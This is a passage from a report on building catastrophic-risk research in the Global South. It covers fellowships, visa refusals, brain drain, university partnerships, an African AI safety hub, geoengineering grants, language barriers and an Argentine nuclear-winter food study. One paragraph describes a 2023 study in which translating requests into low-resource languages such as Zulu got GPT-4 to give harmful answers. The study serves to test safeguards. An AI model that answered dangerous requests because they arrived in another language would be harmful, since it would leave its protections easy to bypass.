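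Ogar (2024), in *Impact Academy Global AI Safety Fellowship 2025 (Fully-funded)*, lists qualifications of an ideal candidate, such as a first-author paper on machine learning, a year or more at a leading technology firm, or a score in the top 1% of a competitive exam. Selection took four to six weeks, and pay depended on the fellow's location. Accepting exam results could help a gifted student in Kanpur who has no contacts in the field and can't afford months of unpaid research. An AI safety fellowship would be of no use to an expert on famine. Impact Academy doesn't seem to have published how many fellows it placed or where they came from, so a funder can learn more from the fellowship's design than from its record.

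### Visas

The next table shows the share of US visitor visa (B visa) applications refused in the 2025 fiscal year, by nationality. The figures come from the US State Department's *Adjusted Refusal Rate*.

| Nationality | Refused | Nationality | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nepal | 69% | Philippines | 31% |
| Kenya | 68% | Indonesia | 27% |
| Ghana | 64% | India | 22% |
| Bangladesh | 61% | Brazil | 15% |
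| Nigeria | 57% | South Africa | 12% |
| Pakistan | 52% | Argentina | 7% |

Visa refusal rates vary so much between countries that a scheme for the whole Global South could end up hosting mostly South Africans and Argentines. The rate for Bangladesh was 46% in fiscal 2024, according to the US State Department's *Adjusted Refusal Rate*. Rates can also change quickly.

At a 57% refusal rate, a centre that wanted three Nigerian visitors would need to select seven. The odds for visiting lecturers are probably better, because the figures cover all applicants, including tourists, and a lecturer with a permanent job and a funded invitation is a stronger applicant than most. Long research stays in the United States usually need an exchange visa, which these figures don't cover. Still, it is unrealistic to budget as if every visitor will arrive.

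Britain refuses fewer people. It issued visas in 66.5% of its decisions on African visitors in 2025, against 79.1% worldwide, according to Intelpoint's *Nearly 89% of UK Study Visa decisions for Africans were approved*. The remaining decisions include withdrawn and lapsed applications as well as refusals. A gap already existed in 2018, when Britain refused 27% of African applicants and 12% of all applicants, according to EIN, an immigration law site.

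The immigration lawyer Houchill (2025) warns that visa rules define quite narrowly what visitors may do. A programme that pays a salary may therefore need to get its fellows work visas, for which Africans' success rate was 71.6%, compared with 86.5% worldwide. Organisers should take legal advice before deciding whether to call the money a salary or a stipend.

Both countries have changed their rules since the start of 2025. In June 2025 the United States introduced a travel ban covering 19 countries, The American Bazaar reported. BUILA's *US visa refusals hit decade high* describes Nigerian students as currently blocked from studying there. By Intelpoint's count, the United States issued 37% fewer visitor visas to Africans in 2025, though some of the fall may be because fewer people applied.

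Britain has refused student visas to nationals of Afghanistan, Cameroon, Myanmar and Sudan since 26 March 2026, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The rule would stop a Sudanese doctoral student from enrolling at Cambridge, but it doesn't apply to visitor visas. Colombians and Jordanians could visit without a visa for a time but now need one again (UK Home Office, *How many people come to the UK each year?*, 2026). A Colombian researcher who visited without a visa two years ago may not realise that one is now required.

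Late visa decisions can ruin a visit, as refusals can. Less than two weeks before a 2019 African studies conference in Edinburgh, more than 100 African scholars were still waiting for a visa decision. By the opening morning, Britain had granted about 200 visas and reversed ten refusals, according to Research Professional News' *Backlash over conference visa denial* (2019). Refusals are therefore worth challenging, but a scholar who gets a visa the day before a conference may already have given up the flight.

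ERA leaves less time than CRASSH's standard of four months. Its second interviews for winter 2027 take place in early October and the fellowship starts on 18 January, so even an immediate offer leaves about three and a half months. Impact Academy's schedule was tighter still. Someone who applied at the deadline of 31 December 2024 might have waited until mid-February for a result, but the programme expected people to be available from February or March. As a fallback, it promised fellows with visa delays a place in a shared office at an AI safety hub elsewhere.

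Every programme should have a fallback in case a visa doesn't come. The visitor could start remotely, the host could travel instead, or the group could meet in a country that its members can enter more easily, as the Cape Town fellowship's organisers hoped to do. Applicants usually lose the visa fee when a government refuses them. In 2024, Africans paid €60 million for European short-stay applications that failed, according to Semafor's *Rejected visa application to Europe cost Africa $68M* (2025). A funder that invites someone to apply should repay the fee whatever the result, since a hundred pounds or so matters much more to the applicant than to the funder.

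### Brain drain

A visit to an established centre can also lead to a job there. ERA offers its best fellows paid positions of six months or more after the fellowship, and Impact Academy said that fellows who did well could continue full-time with their hosts. A university in Kampala that gave its only AI researcher three months' leave could lose that researcher to such an offer.

ERA's *Alumni outcomes* names 27 successful fellows, who work at places such as the UK AI Security Institute, RAND and the Centre for the Governance of AI. None of their employers is based in the Global South. The list is a selection from more than 200 fellows, and so few of them seem to have come from poorer countries that it can't show whether the programme draws people away from those countries.

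The usual reply to worries about brain drain is that people who leave send back skills and contacts. They can write papers with former colleagues, recommend students, or tell a friend at home about a grant. Abungu is a good example, having built ILINA in Nairobi while keeping ties to Cambridge. But he also kept a post at Strathmore, and one founder's experience isn't enough to tell what most emigrants do.

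AfOx claims that its fellows' partnerships with Oxford have led to joint publications, new projects and substantial research funding. Its call for applications gives no numbers, and fellows had to find an Oxford collaborator before applying, so they might have published together anyway. If the claim is right, it is evidence for short visits by people who keep their jobs in Africa, not for emigration. No one appears to have tracked how many visitors in catastrophic-risk research go home, or how many still work with their hosts a few years later, and such collaboration is hard to measure.

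Without that evidence, the best guide to how much a country loses when someone leaves is how hard that person would be to replace. India has many programmers, so it loses little if one moves to London to work on AI safety, and the research may benefit everyone. A country with three specialists in dangerous pathogens would lose much more if one left. The loss is also smaller if the person had no prospect of research work at home or already had an offer abroad.

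CRASSH reduces the danger by taking only people with a post to return to, and it may prefer those who trained and made their careers in the Global South. A secure job probably also helps with the visa, because officials want evidence that a visitor will leave. A programme that advertises full-time work afterwards may make it harder for visitors to prove they will.

A funder would do better to make returning home attractive than to require it, because a requirement is hard to enforce and unfair to visitors whose posts disappear while they are away. For £5,000, roughly what Birmingham pays for a whole visit, it could buy a returning lecturer out of some teaching for six months, leaving time to continue the work begun at the centre.

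## Setting up partnerships with universities

A lecturer who spends three months in Cambridge usually returns home to a department where nobody else studies catastrophic risks. A partnership with the lecturer's home university can provide students, a course to teach and perhaps a colleague. It takes longer to arrange than a fellowship because the university has to approve it. If the partnership creates a new degree, the funding also has to last until the students who enrol have graduated.

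The best comparisons come from neighbouring fields. The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, at the University of Cape Town (UCT), mostly studies AI harms well short of a global catastrophe. Since 2018, the Degrees Initiative has paid teams in poorer countries to study solar geoengineering, a proposed way of cooling the planet that could itself cause serious harm.

### Finding a host and a question

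A partnership needs at least one academic at the host university who wants the work to happen. In Cape Town, much depends on Jonathan Shock, an associate professor of mathematics. Shock writes in *About the Convenor* that he also runs a research group, is interim director of the university's AI Initiative, co-leads the hub and leads a separate project to build a computing cluster. Someone in that position can find students and computers quickly. But he can't give much of his week to any one project, and if he left, several would suffer at once. A funder should ask for a second academic with authority to spend the grant, and talk to that person separately.

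It also helps to ask what work the academic did on the subject before funding was available. Someone who has already supervised a thesis on pandemics or AI safety will probably keep going if the grant ends. A speech by the vice-chancellor is welcome, but it is little indication of who will teach the course.

The university then has to agree. UCT's *IDRC call for concept notes* required researchers to get approval through the university's own system before applying for money to study the social and economic effects of AI in Africa. They also needed short CVs, legal registration documents, a budget in local currency and a signed letter of commitment from each participating organisation. Large universities have staff for this, but a new think tank in Lilongwe may not, so a funder could ask only shortlisted applicants for all these documents.

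Funders differ in how much say they give the host over the research question. The Degrees Initiative fixes the subject and lets each team choose the question. The Cape Town hub set the topic of a master's fellowship before advertising it. The student would map the harms that AI causes in Africa and the gaps in how governments deal with them. A set topic can help a student who has never designed a study. Experienced researchers usually know which questions matter in their own country, so they should help write the proposal. If a group in Cambridge settles the question before looking for an African partner, the partner will probably end up only collecting data.

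### Parachute research

In parachute research, outsiders collect data or ideas in a poorer country and local researchers get little control or credit. Suppose a British group wants to know how Malawi would feed itself after a nuclear war. It visits for two weeks, interviews farmers, copies twenty years of harvest records from a local agronomist and thanks her in a footnote. The paper may be accurate, but the agronomist can't use it to get her next grant, and the ministry hears about it from a British press office. The group may also have missed something she would have mentioned if it had asked her to help design the study.

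African researchers complain about this most in medicine. The Pan African Medical Journal's *There is hope for equity in global health research for Africa* calls the number of African first and last authors on research done in Africa dishearteningly low. These positions count most in medical science because the first author has usually done most of the work and the last has usually led the group. The University of South Africa reported that ethicists at a conference on research integrity similarly complained that African scientists too often serve as fieldworkers on studies of their own continent.

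That conference, held in Cape Town in 2022, led to the best-known set of rules on the subject, the *Cape Town Statement on Fostering Research Integrity through Fairness and Equity*, which Horn, Alba and colleagues wrote for a larger working group. About 300 people from some 50 countries, 16 of them African, took part in discussions over 18 months. Simon (2023), in *UCT researchers welcome greater fairness and equity in global research*, reports that the World Conferences on Research Integrity Foundation released the statement in March 2023, together with a commentary in *Nature*. The statement makes 20 recommendations to everyone involved in research, covering a project from its first idea to the use of its findings.

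The statement treats unfairness as a problem of research integrity, like faking data. Horn and colleagues want research to be accurate and replicable, to acknowledge everyone who contributed and, where possible, to lead to policies that local people own and can use. Three of the seven named authors, including the first and the last, work at African organisations.

The recommendations are voluntary, so they matter most when a funder writes them into a contract. Some other rules have more force. The Nagoya Protocol, a 2010 treaty, lets countries require consent and a share of the benefits when foreigners use their genetic resources. Some governments apply it to pathogens, so partners working on pandemics should consult a lawyer before sending any sample across a border. Medical journals' authorship rules can work against fieldworkers, because an author must help write or revise the paper as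 well as contribute to the research. A lead researcher can therefore disqualify the team in Malawi by never showing them the draft. This is against the rules, but editors can't easily detect it.

A good deal of catastrophic-risk research needs no fieldwork, which removes some of these problems. A philosopher in Accra and another in Oxford can write a paper together without collecting blood samples. But ideas are easier to take than samples, and harder to trace. Because drafts in this field circulate privately, someone who suggests an argument on a call may later find it in a paper by people she has never met.

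### Who leads, who holds the budget and who gets credit

In many partnerships the university that signs the contract with the funder has the most power, even if someone at another university is the named leader. Suppose a funder gives a British university $300,000 for the Malawi study. The university takes a fifth for overheads and spends half the rest on its own modeller. The team in Malawi gets $120,000 and needs the British university's permission to move money from travel to salaries. If the Malawian university held the grant, it could hire the modeller for only the few months it needed her.

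A project on AI and intellectual property in Africa shows one way to set up a partnership. According to the University of Ottawa's *Unlocking AI's potential*, Chijioke Okorie of the University of Pretoria leads the project and her university administers the grant. Tesh Dagne of York University in Canada co-leads it, and academics in Cape Town and Ottawa also take part. Open AIR, their research network, puts the award at CAD 750,000. Because Pretoria administers the grant, the Canadians can contribute their expertise but can't drop the African partners halfway through and keep the money.

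Holding the budget is also a burden. The university has to produce accounts in the funder's format, pay partners abroad and repay anything an auditor rejects. If its finance office is slow, researchers may go months without pay. A funder shouldn't insist on local control if the university doesn't want it yet. One compromise is to let a more experienced organisation handle the payments for the first year while the lead researcher in Malawi decides what to buy, and to write the handover date into the contract.

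The table lists what the partners in the Malawi study might put in writing before they start. The terms are illustrative.

| Matter | A possible agreement | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | The agronomist leads, and a named colleague takes over if she leaves | The British partner takes charge by default |
| Changes to the question | Both leaders must agree | The study drifts towards whatever the model can already do |
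| Harvest records | They stay on a server in Malawi, and the agronomist has first use of them for a year | Someone else publishes her data before she does |
| Authorship | She is first author on the food paper and the modeller on the climate paper | They argue about it when the draft is finished |
| Posts | Half of the salary money pays for people employed in Malawi | The grant trains only British researchers |
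| Findings | The ministry gets a briefing before publication but cannot block it | Officials feel ambushed, or censor the paper |

Some of what the partners agree will change. If the modeller ends up doing most of the work on the food paper, she should be first author, so the partners can agree in advance to review the author order when the analysis is done. A two-page agreement is probably enough. A forty-page one takes a university's lawyers six months, and few people read it afterwards.

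Posts and courses need a longer commitment than papers. A funder who pays for a lecturer for three years should ask the university whether it will take over the salary in the fourth, and should treat a vague answer as a no. A course costs less than a new post, since an existing lecturer can teach it, but it usually disappears if that lecturer moves and nobody else has taught it. Paying two people to share the teaching in the first year would reduce that risk.

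### The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security

UCT and the Global Center on AI Governance launched the hub on 28 September 2025 (Julius, 2025, *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*). It was the twelfth AI lab IDRC and the FCDO had supported in sub-Saharan Africa through AI4D, and IDRC describes it as the first dedicated to policy and governance.

UCT has students, a mathematics department and the right to award degrees. The Global Center is a think tank and can't run a degree, but it has contacts in government, including a link to the African Union that a mathematics department alone would have found hard to make. Its chief executive, Rachel Adams, was a lead drafter of the African Union's strategy on AI, according to AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025). One of that strategy's principles is that AI should advance peaceful and prosperous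 societies, which helps to explain the "peace and security" in the hub's name.

The hub plans to spend three years on research, training and influencing policy. The UCT AI Initiative lists two courses at honours level, which in South Africa means a year of study after a first degree. One is an interdisciplinary course on AI safety, peace and security in Africa. The other, on technical AI safety, comes from the mathematics department. The hub also plans:

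- free online courses for the other AI4D laboratories;
- workshops on red-teaming, in which people try to make an AI system misbehave so that its makers can fix it;
- a course in AI diplomacy for African policymakers;
- hackathons every three months, and exchanges with researchers abroad.

The UK government's *UK announces major AI for development initiatives at G20 in South Africa* adds open-access research and tools for detecting risks in several African languages to the hub's planned work. This is a lot of work for a group that advertises only five places above honours level, one of them for a doctorate. Shock and Adams both also run other organisations, and the hub describes its staff only as a team of multidisciplinary experts. A funder considering adding money should ask how many people work there full-time.

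Neither funder gave a figure for the hub when announcing it, though both gave one for a separate alliance to evaluate AI tools, which the UK valued at £2.75 million. Another AI4D grant, for IDRC's *Lab for the Ethics, Policy and Scaling of Responsible AI (LEPSAI)*, provides CAD 1,977,900 over four years, or about CAD 494,000 a year. At the same rate, the three-year hub would cost about CAD 1.5 million, but this is a guess based on a different laboratory.

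IDRC's *Africa Compute Initiative*, which funds computing power, has CAD 8,373,900 over three years, more than five times as much per year as LEPSAI. It is separate from the hub, though Shock leads it and UCT will house the machines. The cluster should have about 100 active users in its first year and 300 within three years, at five or more institutions, according to iAfrica's *University of Cape Town to Build Africa's Largest AI-Dedicated GPU Compute Cluster*. If it works as planned, technical safety researchers in Africa will depend less on companies for computing time, though they will share the cluster with astronomers and climate modellers.

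By late 2026, a year after the launch, the hub had invited applications for its master's fellowship on mapping AI harms, which runs from 2026 to 2028. The UCT AI Initiative's site carries a notice, dated 26 August 2026, that applications have closed. The site still lists the two honours courses under planned programmes. The Global Center on AI Governance counts a paper on an African agenda for AI safety among its work in this area, but that paper came out in August 2025, before the hub's launch.

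One year is too short a time to judge a university project. The first students on a course that started in 2026 would be finishing it about now. By the end of 2027, the hub's funders should be able to find out whether the courses ran, how many people finished them and whether the language tools exist. If they can't, the hub planned more than its staff could do.

### Whether the hub works on catastrophic risk

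The hub's leaders don't describe it as a centre for catastrophic risk. At the launch, Shock said that existential risks are important, but that much of the world's AI safety research had focused on them and far less on AI's effects on peace and security in Africa. His examples were disinformation during elections, surveillance and the effect on jobs. UCT AI Initiative also mentions harms to women and girls from AI-generated content.

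Some of the plans could still be useful to someone worried about catastrophes.

| Part of the hub's work | Connection with catastrophic risk |
|---|---|
| Honours course in technical AI safety | Fairly strong, since graduates could work on the control of advanced systems |
| Red-teaming workshops | Moderate, because the skills carry over to tests for dangerous abilities |
| Tools in African languages | Moderate, if they include tests of whether safeguards work in those languages |
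| AI diplomacy course | Depends on whether it covers risks from the most advanced systems |
| Research on surveillance | Indirect, through the danger of a lasting dictatorship |
| Research on disinformation and jobs | Weak for most projects |

Language skills are useful in catastrophic-risk research. In 2023, researchers at Brown University got harmful answers out of GPT-4 by translating requests into languages such as Zulu, because its makers had trained it to refuse mainly in English. Companies have improved their models since. But if a later model would explain in even one language how to make a pathogen, people everywhere could use a translation program to ask it. Someone who speaks Zulu and knows how to test models would be well placed to check for this weakness in Zulu.

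*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025), which came before the hub, goes somewhat further. It proposes an African AI safety institute that would try to improve understanding of large-scale AI risks on the continent and test locally designed tools against them. "Large-scale" could mean a fraud that hits a million people, but it could also mean an AI system that nobody can switch off.

The development funders have their own priorities, though these may not explain the hub's emphasis. IDRC's *Artificial Intelligence for Development* lists health, gender equality, education, farming and adaptation to climate change as the sectors in which AI4D supports new uses of AI.

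But people in the region who work on AI policy hold similar views, and it would be condescending to assume they got them from Ottawa. Chinasa Okolo, who gave the keynote at the launch, said that Western approaches dominate AI safety and often leave out how people live in the Global South. Orembo's *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026) criticises the UN Secretary-General for assuming that countries already agree on what safety means. At a roundtable in February 2026, the ambassador Philip Tigo worried about AI systems that take African data, keep the profits elsewhere and leave the continent dependent (Digital Watch, *Toward Collective Action*, 2026). Shock also spoke there about immediate risks.

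The funders probably had more influence on which project got money than on what its leaders believe. A university group with the same skills but a stronger interest in extreme risks would have been less likely to get AI4D funding. Comparing the hub's first proposal with the contract it signed would show whether the funders changed anything.

Other donors would like to influence the hub. The organisers of the Cape Town fellowship hoped its results would inform the hub's research, according to Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*. This is fine if the hub is free to ignore their wishes.

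A catastrophic-risk funder could pay for something the hub lacks without asking it to change direction. A second doctoral place is an obvious choice. If living costs, fees and computing came to $20,000 a year, three years would cost $60,000, about the same as three places on that fellowship. The funder could limit the place to the safety of advanced systems and let the student and supervisor choose the question. If nobody at the hub wants to supervise such a student, the funder should spend the money elsewhere.

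### The Degrees Initiative

Scientists most often discuss a form of solar geoengineering, or solar radiation modification (SRM), in which aircraft would spread fine, reflective particles in the stratosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do. This might prevent some of the worst effects of extreme warming, but it might also weaken the monsoon or start a conflict between a country that wants it and one that doesn't. If a war or an economic collapse grounded the aircraft after decades of use, most of the warming the particles had offset would return within years, giving farmers and ecosystems very little time to adapt.

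Until 2018, scientists in rich countries had done almost all of the modelling of solar radiation management (SRM), though it would most affect people who depend on rain and live near the limit of the heat they can tolerate. The Degrees Initiative, a non-governmental organisation then called the SRM Governance Initiative, set up a fund with TWAS, the World Academy of Sciences, to change that. TWAS's *DECIMALS Fund* announced grants of up to $70,000 for scientists from developing countries to study how SRM might affect their own region.

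| Round | Teams | Money | Examples of subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| First modelling grants | 8 | Up to $70,000 each | Dust storms in the Middle East, drought in Southern Africa, cholera in South Asia |
| Expansion of the modelling fund | 15 | Two-year grants | Water shortages in Central Africa, Andean glaciers, loss of land mammals |
| Extensions in 2025 | 10 of the teams first funded in 2023 | Not stated | Cyclones in the Southern Hemisphere, glaciers |
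| First social science grants | 9 | Up to $45,000 for a team or $25,000 for one person | Economics, ethics, public opinion, governance |

TWAS's *Announcing SRM geoengineering research groups in the Global South* gives the figures for the first round, and Reynolds (2023), in *CfP*, gives the limits on social science grants.

Independent reviewers choose the Degrees Initiative's modelling teams, and the scientists define their own questions. After adding a second large group of teams, the initiative had supported 26 modelling projects in 21 countries, with over 150 scientists, and called itself the largest SRM research programme in the world. It has since reached 27 countries, according to its *Expansion Grants*, which announces another type of grant for its modellers.

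All this cost surprisingly little. The modelling fund totals more than $1.8 million for 150 researchers, according to *Researchers to study the potential local impacts of solar radiation modification*, from the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, which hosts one of the teams. That is about $69,000 per project and $12,000 per researcher, for work that usually takes a couple of years. A place on the three-month Cape Town fellowship cost $20,500.

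The grants can be this small because most of the scientists presumably already had a university salary, a desk and a degree in climate science, and no Indian university had to be persuaded to set up a department. The money pays for research assistants, students and time. IISc's team, for example, includes Anu Xavier, a research associate who was new to the subject. The effect on the summer monsoon is an obvious question for the team to study.

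These figures also help to check Gideon Futerman's claim that Degrees spent less than ERA, the Cambridge fellowship, which received a grant of roughly $830,000 from Open Philanthropy. Degrees had given out more than twice that, but over about five years, so it spent less per year on grants than ERA received, if ERA's grant covered one summer. Futerman was therefore probably right about the yearly cost of the grants. The figures leave out Degrees' own staff, workshops and travel, which may well cost as much as the grants, so they are not enough to judge whether he was right about the whole organisation.

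Publications are the obvious result to check. According to the Degrees Initiative's *Ten teams receive renewed funding* (2025), the teams that started in 2023 produced the first SRM modelling studies from Brazil, Chile, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand. IISc credits the fund with earlier firsts in Africa, the Caribbean and the Middle East. Being first is easy in a country where nobody has tried before, and it doesn't show that a study was good. Better evidence would be how often modellers elsewhere use the findings, and how many of the scientists are still working on SRM five years after their grant. The renewed funding does suggest that Degrees was satisfied with ten of the teams.

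A funder interested in food after a nuclear war could copy this model almost directly. A nuclear winter would also come from particles in the stratosphere, though soot would block far more sunlight and heat the air around it. A team that has worked out how SRM would change rainfall in Southern Africa already has many of the skills needed to study a nuclear winter there. Three grants of $70,000 would cost $210,000, about as much as the ten Cape Town fellowships. The model would be harder to copy for AI risk in countries where no university employs anyone who works on it.

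### Whether the grants build support for geoengineering

Opponents of geoengineering think research makes the technology more likely to be used. On this view, each paper makes SRM seem more normal, scientists who have built a career on it want it to continue, and studies from Kenya or Brazil let supporters in rich countries claim that the Global South supports it. In 2022 a group of academics called on governments to agree not to use the technology or fund its development.

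Geoengineering Monitor, a campaign site that opposes geoengineering, argues in *The Degrees Initiative* that institutions in the Global North dominate the initiative and influence the research it funds. It also objects that most of the modelling teams study particles in the stratosphere and that two-thirds of the modelling studies use worst-case climate scenarios.

The complaint about scenarios is the most interesting, because the choice of scenario can decide the answer. If a study compares a world with SRM to one with runaway emissions, SRM tends to look good because the alternative is so hot. If it compares SRM with rapid emissions cuts, the benefits look smaller and the side effects more prominent. One innocent reason to use the extreme case is that large changes are easier to tell apart from ordinary variation in the weather. Small teams also tend to analyse simulations that a big centre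 has already run. One of the most widely used early sets, from the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, assumed very high emissions. A team in Jamaica could therefore choose its own question and still depend on an American centre's choice of which future to simulate.

Degrees has a reasonable answer to the charge of promoting SRM. It says its mission is to help the Global South evaluate the technology independently, and its first call was for research on whether SRM might reduce climate risks or add to them. A study showing that SRM would spread cholera in South Asia would give opponents their best argument. Without these grants, Americans and Europeans would still research SRM, and the Bangladeshi government would have to rely on their models when somebody proposed to put particles over its territory.

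That answer deals better with bias in the findings than with the worry that research makes SRM seem normal. A team can report every side effect honestly and still add to the impression that SRM is a serious option. Scientists also can't use the money to show that a country would do better with drought-resistant crops, because the fund pays only for research on SRM. The social science programme helps somewhat, since its nine teams can study ethics and governance, according to the Degrees Initiative's *First of its kind funding programme launches for Global South researchers*. Someone who thinks nobody should ever use SRM could presumably apply.

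On balance the grants seem worth making, since countries that would live with the consequences need people who can check the claims. But Degrees could do more to answer its critics by paying for simulations with lower emissions and publishing the share of its studies that find serious harm. A catastrophic-risk funder faces much the same suspicion when it pays a university to study dangers the funder already believes in. It could invite at least one critic to help choose the grants.

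## Working in languages other than English

Most of the programmes described so far run in English. ILINA began with English-speaking Africa, and fellows in Cambridge or Cape Town have to write drafts and question speakers in English. A funder who supports only such programmes will reach few people in Latin America and French-speaking Africa beyond those who already write English well. Funders can instead help researchers with the extra effort that English takes, or fund work in another language from the start.

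### What English costs a researcher

The most detailed figures come from environmental science. For *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science* (*PLOS Biology*, 2023), Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues surveyed 908 researchers between June and October 2021. The participants were Japanese (294), British (112), Spanish (108), Bangladeshi (106), Bolivian (100), Nepali (82), Ukrainian (66) and Nigerian (40), and all had published at least one English-language paper as first author. The team classed Spain, Bolivia and Ukraine as having moderate English proficiency, and Japan, Nepal and Bangladesh as having low proficiency. The first three rows of the table cover only researchers who had published a single paper in English.

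| | Native speakers | Moderate English | Low English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra time to read a paper | – | 47% | 91% |
| Extra time to write a paper | – | 51% | 30% |
| Have had a paper rejected because of its English | 14% | 38% | 36% |
| Journals often or always ask them to improve the English | 3% | 43% | 43% |
| Extra time to prepare a talk | – | 94% | 38% |

A doctoral student could lose up to 19 working days a year, or about 8% of the total, just from reading more slowly in English. For the $45,000 post costed earlier, that time would cost the funder about $3,700.

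Oddly, the low-English group needed less extra time than the moderate one for writing and talks. Amano and colleagues suspect survivorship bias elsewhere in their results, and it may explain this too. Where few people learn good English, those who struggled with it may have left research before the survey. Participants also estimated their own times, so the percentages are less precise than they look.

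About 30% of early-career researchers from Japan and Spain said they often or always avoided English-language conferences because they lacked confidence in the language, and about half avoided giving talks. Travel grants won't help researchers who stay home for this reason.

Colombian biologists surveyed for *Disadvantages in preparing and publishing scientific papers* (2020) estimated that writing an article took them about 97 hours longer in English than in Spanish. That is nearly two-fifths of the time ILINA's 2024 fellows had for their projects. Yet the biologists seemed to prefer reading and writing articles in English, presumably because their colleagues abroad read English. So a funder who assumes that a Colombian researcher wants to publish in Spanish may be wrong.

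Selection committees can also misjudge applicants by counting only their English papers. According to *Language, economic and gender disparities widen the scientific productivity gap* (2025), early- and mid-career non-native English speakers had published more papers across all languages than native speakers had.

### What AI translation has changed

The 2021 survey took place more than a year before ChatGPT was released, and few of the participants used machine translation. Amano and colleagues already hoped that such tools would help people who couldn't afford a professional editor. In 2026 a chatbot can correct a researcher's English or translate a whole paper in minutes, for little or no money.

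The gap in writing time has probably shrunk a good deal as a result, along with rejections for bad English. Reading is probably easier too, though how much easier is a guess, and a funder shouldn't quote the 2021 percentages as current. The conference figures may be less out of date, because a translation app is little help to someone answering a hostile question in front of a hundred people or joining a conversation over dinner.

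Machine translation can also get the field's technical terms wrong. Spanish has one word, *seguridad*, for both safety and security, so "AI safety" and "AI security" can come out the same. *Bioseguridad* may mean preventing laboratory accidents or preventing the theft of a pathogen. The translated sentence reads well either way, so readers who rely on the translation are less likely to notice a mistake than those who can read the original.

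Funders can now accept applications in any language at almost no cost. They should still hold the interview in the applicant's language, with an interpreter if necessary, because a chatbot may have written much of the English in the application.

### A pilot in Spain and a team from Latin America

The main example of catastrophic-risk work in Spanish is the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG), which was called Riesgos Catastróficos Globales until late 2023. It began as a pilot by three Spanish speakers, Jaime Sevilla, Juan García and Ángela María Aristizábal. Sevilla explains in *Improving the Public Management of Global Catastrophic Risks in Spain* (2021) that they chose Spain because they shared a language and culture with its civil servants, and because the field had neglected countries other than the United Kingdom and the United States.

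They built a Spanish website with introductory articles and a directory of experts. They also interviewed the directors of six organisations in Spain's civil protection system and wrote a report on how the system identifies and ranks risks. The interviews gave them contacts as well as information, and Madrid City Hall was ready to sign an agreement for help with its risk plans.

A newly hired team took over Riesgos Catastróficos Globales in early 2023, with Sevilla and García as directors. Sevilla also ran Epoch, which studies trends in AI, and García was a research manager at ALLFED. *Introducing the new Riesgos Catastróficos Globales team* (Sevilla, García and colleagues, 2023) describes the staff, including a Colombian geologist, a Colombian anthropologist, a Mexican food engineer and a Colombian lawyer with 11 years of public-sector work on trade, foreign relations and defence. The team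 chose three subjects: food during a nuclear winter, disease surveillance in Latin America, and AI regulation in Spain, which was to be a testing ground for the European Union's new AI law. It had money for only three months and started with food.

After two months, Riesgos Catastróficos Globales published a candid review of its own work. The team had written a 60-page report on Argentina's food supply, two short articles and, with the Simon Institute, two statements on United Nations policy papers. But the website received only about 1,000 visits, mainly from Colombia, Spain and the United States. The staff knew little of the field's literature when they started. Quality control relied heavily on the directors, who were short of time, and the organization acknowledged that it had probably published some mistakes.

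A thousand visits may be enough for a report like this one, which needs perhaps thirty readers in Argentine ministries, some of whom the team had already interviewed. The weak quality control is more worrying, because officials who can't check a nuclear winter model have to trust that someone else did. García was one of the few Spanish speakers able to check it, but he worked for ALLFED, which had helped to produce the report, so an outside reviewer would have been better.

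### How Argentina could feed itself and its neighbours

The report deals with an abrupt sunlight reduction scenario, such as nuclear winter or the similar effects of a large eruption or asteroid impact. ORCG's strategy statement, *Teoría de Cambio*, cites a 2022 modelling study by Xia and colleagues in which Argentina and Uruguay keep relatively good conditions for feeding their people.

ORCG later published the calculations in a journal paper, *Soluciones alimentarias resilientes para evitar la hambruna masiva durante un invierno nuclear*. In one scenario, a war sends 150 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere. If Argentina did nothing, its gross food production could fall to 30% of today's level. Net production would be about 1,500 kilocalories per person per day, which means famine. With the right changes, net production could reach 7,800 to 14,000 kilocalories, or three to six times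 what Argentines need.

IICA's *Resilient food solutions to avoid mass starvation during a nuclear winter*, a summary by an agricultural institute for the Americas, gives the main changes:

- People would eat crops that now go to livestock and biofuel. An animal gives back only a fraction of the calories it eats, so this saves a lot of food quickly.
- The government would ration food.
- Farmers would move crops to places where they could still ripen.
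- They would also build simple greenhouses and grow algae, both of which take longer to produce much food.

Argentina has about 46 million people, so the surplus could feed roughly 90 to 230 million others. The lower figure is about twice the combined population of Chile, Bolivia, Paraguay and Uruguay. The higher figure is slightly less than the population of those four countries plus Brazil, which would still grow some of its own food. These estimates assume that farms could get diesel, seed and fertiliser, some of which Argentina imports from countries that might no longer be selling.

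Local knowledge matters most for working out who would order farmers to slaughter their cattle, and whether a government facing shortages would allow grain exports. Argentina has restricted beef and wheat exports before to hold down prices at home, so whether it would feed its neighbours depends on politics as well as yields.

RCG's *Food Security in Argentina* makes eight recommendations based on modelling and interviews. Some concern communication and supplies, and the others concern the production and redirection of food. The report suggests public bodies that could carry out its policies. It also recommends that the government draw up contingency plans and set up a working group across departments, according to IICA's *Food security in Argentina*.

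The obvious place for such a group is SINAGIR, the national disaster risk management system, which brings together ministries, provinces and civil-society organisations. In an emergency, the agriculture authorities would probably have to redirect the grain. INTA, the state's farm research institute, could test which crops survive the cold and advise farmers through its local offices. If a plan named only "the government", each of these bodies would wait for another to act first.

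In a foreword to Riesgos Catastróficos Globales' *Food Security in Argentina*, the writer pointed out that the national plan didn't cover the scenario and invited the group to join SINAGIR's advisory council. By mid-2023, according to a fundraising appeal, the group had joined the official register of associations and been invited to contribute to the 2024–2030 national plan. Jorge Torres, Mónica Ulloa and colleagues (2023) report in *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG) Recap 2023* that by December the group's chapter was in the working manual of the commission on information and risk scenarios.

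A chapter in a working manual is a good result for nine months' work, but the government may never have adopted it. Argentina got a new president that same month. A year later, ORCG wrote only that it was working to get its recommendations into the plans of various South American governments, and did not claim that the plan covered the scenario.

The staff introduced in March 2023 were all Colombian, Mexican or Spanish, and they learned about Argentina by interviewing people there. A shared language let one small team do this in several countries, which would have been much harder for a team that needed interpreters. An Argentine group might still have known more, especially about what would survive a change of government.

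### ORCG from 2023 to 2026

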